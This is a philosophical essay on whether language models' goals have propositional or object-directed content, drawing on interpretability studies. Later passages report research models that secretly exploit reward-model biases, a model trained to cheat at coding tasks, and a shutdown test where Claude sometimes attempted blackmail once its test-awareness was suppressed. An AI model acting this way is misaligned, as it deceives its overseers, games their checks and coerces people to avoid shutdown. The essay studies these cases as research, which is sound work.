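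Measurements can help by showing which factors an agent's goals vary with. Arike and colleagues put the same pressure on every model and found a distinct pattern of drift in each, which differences in ability didn't fully explain. Molinaro and colleagues found that repeated runs of one model were much alike. Both results suggest that something in the trained weights helps determine what an agent pursues. But a single reminder in the instructions also changed how far Arike's agents drifted, so the weights alone don't account for the goal.

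Shanahan and his colleagues describe what models do as role play. On this view, many goals belong most naturally to the character a model plays. An actor who plays Macbeth doesn't want the Scottish crown, but Macbeth does, and we can predict the actor's lines from Macbeth's ambition. If a model plays a careful programmer in one conversation and a reckless one in another, the change of goals is no more puzzling than an actor's change of part. The comparison is weaker when the model has tools, because a model playing a reckless programmer may really delete the database, while an actor playing Macbeth doesn't really kill anyone. To predict the deletion, an observer needs to know what the character wants and what might make the model stop playing it.

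The choice of bearer can even change what would fulfil a goal. Suppose that the colleague who fixed the bug on Monday was another run of the same model, and that Tuesday's agent wants to be the one who makes the tests pass. If this goal belongs to the weights, the earlier run has already fulfilled it, and Tuesday's agent has no reason to undo the fix. If it belongs to the conversation, the earlier run's fix does not fulfil it. A goal that the tests pass, whoever makes them pass, would be fulfilled in either case.

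## What the internal states of models represent

We could also look inside Tuesday's agent to try to learn which of these goals it had. Researchers can record every number that a neural network computes and change any of them, in work they call mechanistic interpretability. If this work could find the agent's goal directly, we wouldn't have to infer the goal's content from what the agent does when somebody switches off the grader or fixes the bug first.

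Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes finding a system's concepts from finding its propositional attitudes. A researcher might discover that a model is using the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge without discovering that it believes the bridge is large. Chalmers argues that knowing the concepts alone isn't enough. If *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, because a system that represents a war might believe that one has broken out or have war as its goal.

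He would like researchers to build systems that log a model's attitudes as it runs. For a chess program, the log might record the goal that it win, the judgement (with a probability of 0.8) that moving its queen to f8 will win, and then the goal that it make that move. A log of concepts would contain only items like *win*, *queen* and *f8*, and a program trying to lose could produce the same list.

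The reasoning that many models already write out before they answer resembles the log Chalmers wants, but he warns that it often misstates why the model gave its answer and leaves a good deal out. It also consists of sentences, which express propositions whether or not the internal states that produced them have propositional content.

### Whether aversion can replace "not"

An objectualist can answer the example about killing humans without putting "not" into the content of any goal. They can say that one system is drawn to killing humans and the other is averse to it, so the two systems have different attitudes toward the same object.

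This separates the two systems, but the object of the attitude is now "killing humans", which already combines the two concepts. Giving each concept its own attraction or aversion wouldn't be enough. A medical robot that should kill bacteria and save humans can't rely on a general preference between killing and saving. Like the model that would rather write a poem but delete a recipe, it needs an attitude to the combination of a verb and its object.

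Aversion also can't replace every "not". In "don't delete tests that don't pass", an aversion to deleting could replace the first "don't", but the second helps specify which tests. Beliefs need negation too, since believing that a test hasn't passed isn't a form of aversion to it. An objectualist who accepts propositional beliefs must therefore assume that the network can represent negation somewhere.

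*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that lists the words a model's internal activity disposes it to say, now or later. In an experiment on Anthropic's Claude models, the researchers told a model to copy out a sentence while thinking about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, or while not thinking about it. Across 40 concepts, the concept reached the top five words in nearly every trial under both instructions, so its presence there did little to show which instruction the model had received.

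The rest of the list differed between the two instructions. When the model was told not to think of the concept, words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%. Neither appeared when it was told to think of the concept. The objectualist would predict roughly this result, in which the object stays the same and a sign of aversion is added. But we can't tell from "bridge" and "damn" whether the model is averse to the bridge, to thinking about it or to disobeying. Gurnee and colleagues also caution that the words might be a response to the instruction itself rather than to a failure to follow it.

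### Chalmers's generalized attitudes

Chalmers expects that ordinary categories such as belief and desire will need refining before they suit AI systems. He proposes looking for "generalized propositional attitudes", which allow for new kinds of attitude and for objects that aren't structured like sentences. A mouse's internal map of its surroundings would count, as would the states of a thermostat that represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims for it to be 70. Because the category includes thermostats, researchers can use it without deciding whether AI systems have minds.

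A map can be wrong and a thermostat can reach its target, so these states have the truth or satisfaction conditions that we need to explain behaviour. In a footnote, Chalmers also considers attitudes whose objects are not propositions of any kind, such as worshipping a thing or intending to perform an action. He admits that using his term for these is "perhaps a stretch", but sees no obviously better one.

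If generalized propositional attitudes include worship, a model whose only attitudes were things like a liking for poetry would count as having them. Finding such attitudes would then be no evidence against objectualism. To settle the dispute about content, it is better to ask whether the state that researchers found in each experiment could be true, false or fulfilled.

### Bridges and cheese

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic searched for concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet. As Chalmers explains, the layer they studied represents each piece of text as a list of perhaps 10,000 numbers, each of which helps to represent many different things. The researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express this list using 34 million units, of which only about 100 are active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed to have an interpretable meaning, although Claude itself did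 the interpreting. One unit responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified the corresponding activity, Claude began to talk about the bridge constantly.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat features like this as the basis of conceptual understanding, one of three kinds they distinguish. The amplified model also resembles the chatbot that turns every conversation towards poetry. A representation that stands for a thing and is neither true nor false changes what the model does, much as Grzankowski's mental names would.

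However, the experiment doesn't distinguish a goal from a belief. Claude might have been drawn to the bridge, or it might have taken every question to be about the bridge. The experiment also doesn't vary Claude's relation to the bridge, since Claude could only mention it. We could give an amplified model two folders of photographs, one with pictures of the bridge and one without, and tell it to delete one folder. A model that liked the bridge should keep the bridge pictures, while a model that merely had the bridge in mind might delete them.

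Asking the model may not help either. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that models can sometimes notice and identify a concept that researchers have injected into their activity, but this doesn't show that they can report whether they have a goal involving that concept.

In 2023, Mini and colleagues studied a network that had learned to move a simulated mouse through a maze to find cheese. They found eleven channels in the network, each laid out like a map, that tracked where the cheese was. By changing the activity in these channels, they could partly control where the mouse went.

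By changing the network's activity, the researchers may have given the mouse a false belief about where the cheese was, leaving its attraction to cheese unchanged, or they may have given it a new place to aim for. The mouse's route fits both interpretations, because the network used the location only to direct the mouse there. Researchers could test this by also training the network to report where the cheese was, then changing the same activity. If both the report and the route changed, that would suggest they had altered something like a belief. If the mouse reported the true location but went elsewhere, they would have altered something more like a goal. In either case, an attraction to cheese and a fixed way of approaching it would be enough to explain the route.

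### Tiles, towers and people in Italy

Some experiments have found internal states that can be true or false. In work that Chalmers describes, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the moves of Othello, a game in which two players fill a board with black and white tiles. They trained probes to read the state of the board from the network's activity, including whether square e4 held a black tile. When they changed the activity to correspond to a white tile there, the network produced moves that suited a white tile.

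This looks like a change of belief, because the network still chose moves to suit the board but acted as if the board were different. The content also seems propositional, because the network has to represent a tile of a particular colour on a particular square before it represents anything true or false.

How researchers describe this content affects what they find. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that classifying the game by black and white gives very different results from classifying it by "my turn" and "your turn". If the network represents tiles as belonging to whoever moves next, a tile on e4 can change from "mine" to "yours" without changing colour. The content would then be self-locating, like the contents Lewis described, and its subject would last for only one move.

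Representing several facts at once raises the problem of binding. If a model represents that Greg lives in Italy and Alice lives in France, the concepts of both people and both countries must be active, but the same concepts would be active if Greg lived in France and Alice in Italy. Feng and colleagues (2024), whose results Chalmers also discusses, trained separate probes to find the names and the countries in a network's activity. A binding probe then identified which name went with which country, because the representations of Greg and Italy had matching values in one part of the network's activity. From these matches, the researchers recovered the proposition that Greg lives in Italy.

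A network that can do this has part of what it needs to distinguish humans killing from humans being killed. But matching tickets only pair things up. If living there is the only link between people and countries in the text, the network only needs to pair Greg with Italy, and the researchers supply "lives in" when they describe the pair. To test whether the network also represents the relation, we could give it text in which Greg lives in Italy but was born in France, and see whether it keeps the two links distinct.

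Editing a model can also produce something less than a belief. Meng and colleagues (2022) altered the language model GPT-J so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as someone who believed the tower was there would. But Chalmers reports that the model didn't name the Eiffel Tower when prompted with "Rome has a tower called". A one-way association from the tower to Rome would explain this better than a belief, and such an association isn't true or false.

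### Alice's trip to the office

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon, writing around 1990, doubted that neural networks could contain separate beliefs. They argued that people ordinarily think of beliefs and desires as distinct causes. For example, Alice may want to send email and see her research assistant, and be able to do both at the office, yet go in today only because of the email. They described a small network that had learned to classify sentences such as "Dogs have fur" as true or false. The same connections stored everything it had learned, so no part of the network was its belief about dogs. They concluded that if human minds work like that, people don't have beliefs and desires as ordinarily understood.

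The Othello experiment counts against applying this conclusion to every network, because Li and colleagues could change what the network represented about a single square. Chalmers also thinks a network can have propositional attitudes without being built around them, as long as they help explain what it does.

Still, the example of Alice shows why ascribing goals can be difficult. If a coding agent edits a test, we may want to know whether it did so because it wanted the tests to pass or because it wanted the user to be satisfied. If no change to the network could remove one of these goals and leave the other, there may be no answer. Objectualists would face the same difficulty with an attraction to passing tests and an attraction to satisfied users, so separability doesn't favour either kind of content.

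### Planned words

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, has looked for intentions in the internal states of language models. In an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast (*#26 Iwan Williams*), he explains that intentions, like desires, serve to change the world rather than describe it. They can concern the distant future and leave details open, but unlike desires they commit us to one course of action, and they shape our further plans.

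One of Williams's candidates is the function vector. Given "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a language model will usually continue with "down". Eric Todd and colleagues found a pattern of activity that helps produce such answers. When they added this pattern to a model given only the word "common", the model produced "rare". Williams compares function vectors to intentions because each represents a task and triggers its performance. Giving the opposite of a word is an act, not a proposition, so function vectors fit the view of philosophers who think that we intend things to do ("do-ables").

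His other candidate comes from research that Anthropic published in 2025. Asked to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active before Claude began the second line, and it influenced the last word and the words before it. Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found similar planning in models with as few as a billion parameters, or adjustable weights. Adding a vector at the end of the first line could change the rhyme, for example to "-ight", and affect the words before it. If that vector stands for any word with the right ending, the plan resembles wanting a sloop but no particular sloop.

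Gurnee and colleagues swapped one word for another inside Claude. To find the direction in the network's activity that corresponds to each word, they first calculated

J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

Here *h* is the activity at one layer and *h*_final is the activity at the last layer, from which the model chooses its words. The derivative measures how a small change in *h* would affect *h*_final, and E averages this over positions in a thousand pieces of text. Averaging picks out what the activity generally disposes the model to say, and not just its effect in one sentence. They then replaced one word's direction with another's and let the model continue:

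| What the model was doing | Swap | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rhyming with "The soldier marched into the night" | "fight" → "light" | "coming fight" became "morning light" |
| Giving the number of legs on the animal that spins webs | "spider" → "ant" | 8 became 6 |
| Choosing A or B after its last choice, A, had made it "happy" | "repeat" → "switch" | A became B |
| Naming a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | "Spanish" → "French" | García Márquez became Victor Hugo |
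| Continuing the Spanish passage | "Spanish" → "French" | It carried on in Spanish |

Swaps like the one from spider to ant succeeded in 54% of trials with the smallest of three models and 70% with each of the other two. The model used a word as a fact about the world in that example, and as a target for its own line in the couplet. Since the same kind of direction served both purposes, we can't tell from a word's direction whether the model believes something or is aiming at something. The difference must lie elsewhere in the network's activity or in what later layers do with the word.

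The plan is presumably that the line end with "fight", but the lens finds only the word "fight", so the relation between the word and the line also has to come from somewhere else. Gurnee and colleagues note that the lens covers only concepts the model can express as a single token. A method that lists words will tend to find things rather than propositions, just as a forced choice between outcomes will find preferences about outcomes.

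It is also hard to tell whether "fight" represents a plan or a prediction. The model writes the line itself, so predicting that the line will end with "fight" may help cause that ending. Researchers could test this by inserting "Prepared to greet the golden" at the start of the line. If the model was predicting "fight", its prediction should change to something like "light", but if it was planning to end with "fight", it should add words that make "fight" fit again.

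Williams concludes that models have states that resemble intentions in some respects, but that the resemblance is weakest in commitment. According to Friedman and Duede, one of his reasons is that a rhyming word the model hasn't chosen continues to influence the line. They reply that people often keep a fallback in mind while carrying out a plan, and let it affect how they proceed. To tell a fallback from a lack of commitment, we would need to see what the model did when its first choice became impossible.

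### Whose goal the model represents

A model can represent a goal without having it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) used probes to find what a user was trying to accomplish with a message, including when the user hadn't stated it. The six models studied represented this intent more reliably than they acted on it. So if a researcher found "the tests pass" represented as a goal inside a coding agent, the agent might only be representing what the user wants.

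In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective. They trained it to believe that the systems scoring its answers had certain biases, such as preferring recipes with chocolate, and to exploit these biases without telling the user. Gurnee and colleagues applied their lens as this model began to answer ordinary questions, such as what 17 times 23 is. "Reward" and "bias" repeatedly appeared among the lens's top 25 words. Neither word appeared in a model without the training.

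The lens had detected an effect of the training. But the two words would also fit a model that believed the scoring was biased and disapproved, or one that wanted to avoid bias even if that meant less reward. Chalmers's problem with *kill* and *humans* therefore arises in a real network too. We know the model's objective was to exploit the biases because Marks and colleagues trained it to do that.

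Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that had learned to cheat at coding tasks. Its developers first trained it on documents describing ways to cheat, then had it practise coding. After the first stage, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were already prominent in its activity when it began to answer harmless coding requests. They became more prominent after it practised coding. The words could therefore reflect something the model had learned about cheating before the coding practice that taught it to cheat.

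A different experiment comes closer to separating beliefs from goals. In a test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it noted that the situation was a test. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it noted this in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. They had apparently removed a belief about the situation that had helped restrain the model, and its other states then sometimes led it to act differently. The experiment doesn't show whether the model wanted to avoid being shut down or to finish its task when it attempted blackmail.

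Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probes from beliefs to goals. Researchers can check the board when they train a probe for a belief about an Othello board, but to train one for the goal that the tests pass, they would need examples of agents they already knew had this goal. Goals are also often about things that haven't happened yet, so researchers can't find them by looking for activity that appears whenever those things are present.

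*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* tries to avoid this problem by starting from choices. It infers a model's preferences among 10,000 tasks and trains a probe to predict them from the model's activity. Such a probe might only detect that a task is a maths problem, for example, if the model usually prefers those. The paper therefore proposes changing the context to change which tasks the model prefers. A probe that detects only the type of task should then fail, while one that detects how much the model values the task should still work.

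This is a good way to distinguish valuing a task from describing it, but it doesn't settle whether the content is propositional. Each task receives one number, and the model would only ever carry the task out. Because this relation never varies, as with gambles for a car or a goat, we can treat the number as the value of either the task or the state of affairs in which the model does it.

### Hunger, liking and memory

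Some human wants start in the body. People get hungry without prompting, and they die if they never eat. A language model has no comparable need to pass tests. If Thagard is right that hunger is directed at food in both people and dogs, that is a reason to think that animals have objectual attitudes, but not that models do, because models don't get hungry.

*Desire homuncularism* argues that the lack of needs makes a deeper difference. It develops Dennett's later suggestion that a genuine mind must consist of parts that care about something in a simpler way. A company still aims at profit after replacing an employee, but a volunteer club's aims change when members join or leave, because the aims come from the members. The goals of language models may be more like the company's, and *Desire homuncularism* endorses Frankish's description of such systems as "conatively bankrupt". Frankish's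 view would explain why researchers have found many states that resemble beliefs and few that resemble desires, but so would the difficulty of training a probe for a goal.

The comparison bears mainly on whether a model really cares about anything, and so on whether it has a mind, but it also bears on the content of the model's goals. Someone can satisfy a company's desire for profit, or seem to, by changing numbers in a spreadsheet, but they could fool the club only by fooling each of its members. Similarly, an agent that tracks test results through a single number may have nothing in it that distinguishes passing tests from a false report of passing tests. That makes it harder to say which proposition its goal concerns, but calling the goal an attraction to passing tests would leave the same uncertainty.

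Evidence that animals can like things without wanting them bears more directly on the form of content. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that rats with almost no dopamine stop seeking food, even when they are starving, but still react with apparent pleasure if someone puts sugar in their mouths. If liking can survive without wanting, it isn't just a collection of goals, which fits the objectualists' claim that we should treat liking and wanting differently. The finding doesn't prove that liking has no propositional content, since the rats might like that they are tasting sugar.

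Researchers could test for a similar separation in a language model by looking for activity that responds favourably to poetry in any context, then suppressing whatever makes the model bring poetry up. If the favourable response survived and still affected how the model described or protected poems, that would be some reason to say the model has a liking for poetry apart from its goals. The probe for preferred tasks wouldn't be enough, because it is based on the model's choices.

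Memory mostly affects who has a goal and for how long. A person can intend to retire in thirty years, while a chatbot with no stored memories may keep an intention only until the conversation ends. Developers can make an agent's intentions last longer by giving it a file of notes, as they did for the party planner in Smallville. The notes will contain sentences, but that doesn't show that the agent's goal is propositional, just as writing in a diary doesn't show that a person's attraction to poetry is propositional.

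### What the network is for

Friedman and Duede argue that we can't identify a model's attitudes from internal evidence unless we also study its behaviour in many settings. They compare belief with what philosophers call acceptance. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Both states guide what she says, so a probe that finds "the client is innocent" represented as true may not show which state she is in. We would learn more by changing the stakes or the setting, because acceptance depends on what someone is trying to do, while belief should depend mainly on the evidence.

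They borrow another example from neuroscience. Some fish sense their surroundings with a weak electric field, and they change its frequency when another fish's field interferes with it. Experimenters studied this response by applying signals to a fish's whole body. Scientists did not realise that prey produce much more localised signals until they watched the fish hunt. When they applied localised signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

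The same difficulty arises when we label a feature in a coding agent. Suppose a direction in its internal activity is strong whenever the agent expects the tests to pass, and amplifying it makes the agent work harder. If passing tests, high scores and satisfied users always went together in the sessions we used to find this direction, the direction might represent any of them. Even when we look inside the agent, we still have to separate these outcomes, as we did when we studied only its behaviour.

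Interpreting these experiments requires behavioural evidence too. Li and colleagues learned what the Othello network's activity represented partly by changing that activity and observing the network's next move. Some philosophers go further and say that internal evidence is neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting mental states. Friedman and Duede don't go that far, and the blackmail experiment supports their caution, because observers would have seen no attempts at blackmail if the researchers hadn't suppressed the words "fake" and "fictional". *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines internal and behavioural evidence about an agent navigating a grid. For the behavioural evidence, it compares the agent's routes with the best possible ones.

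To find out whether the feature in the coding agent represents a thing or an outcome, we would need to vary what the agent can do with passing tests. We could amplify the feature in one session where the agent can write code, in another where it can only read old reports, and in a third where it must delete either a passing test or a failing one. If the feature made the agent favour passing tests in all three, "drawn to passing tests" would be a fair description of its effect. If it made the agent repair the code but didn't affect what it read or deleted, the description would have to mention repairing the code.
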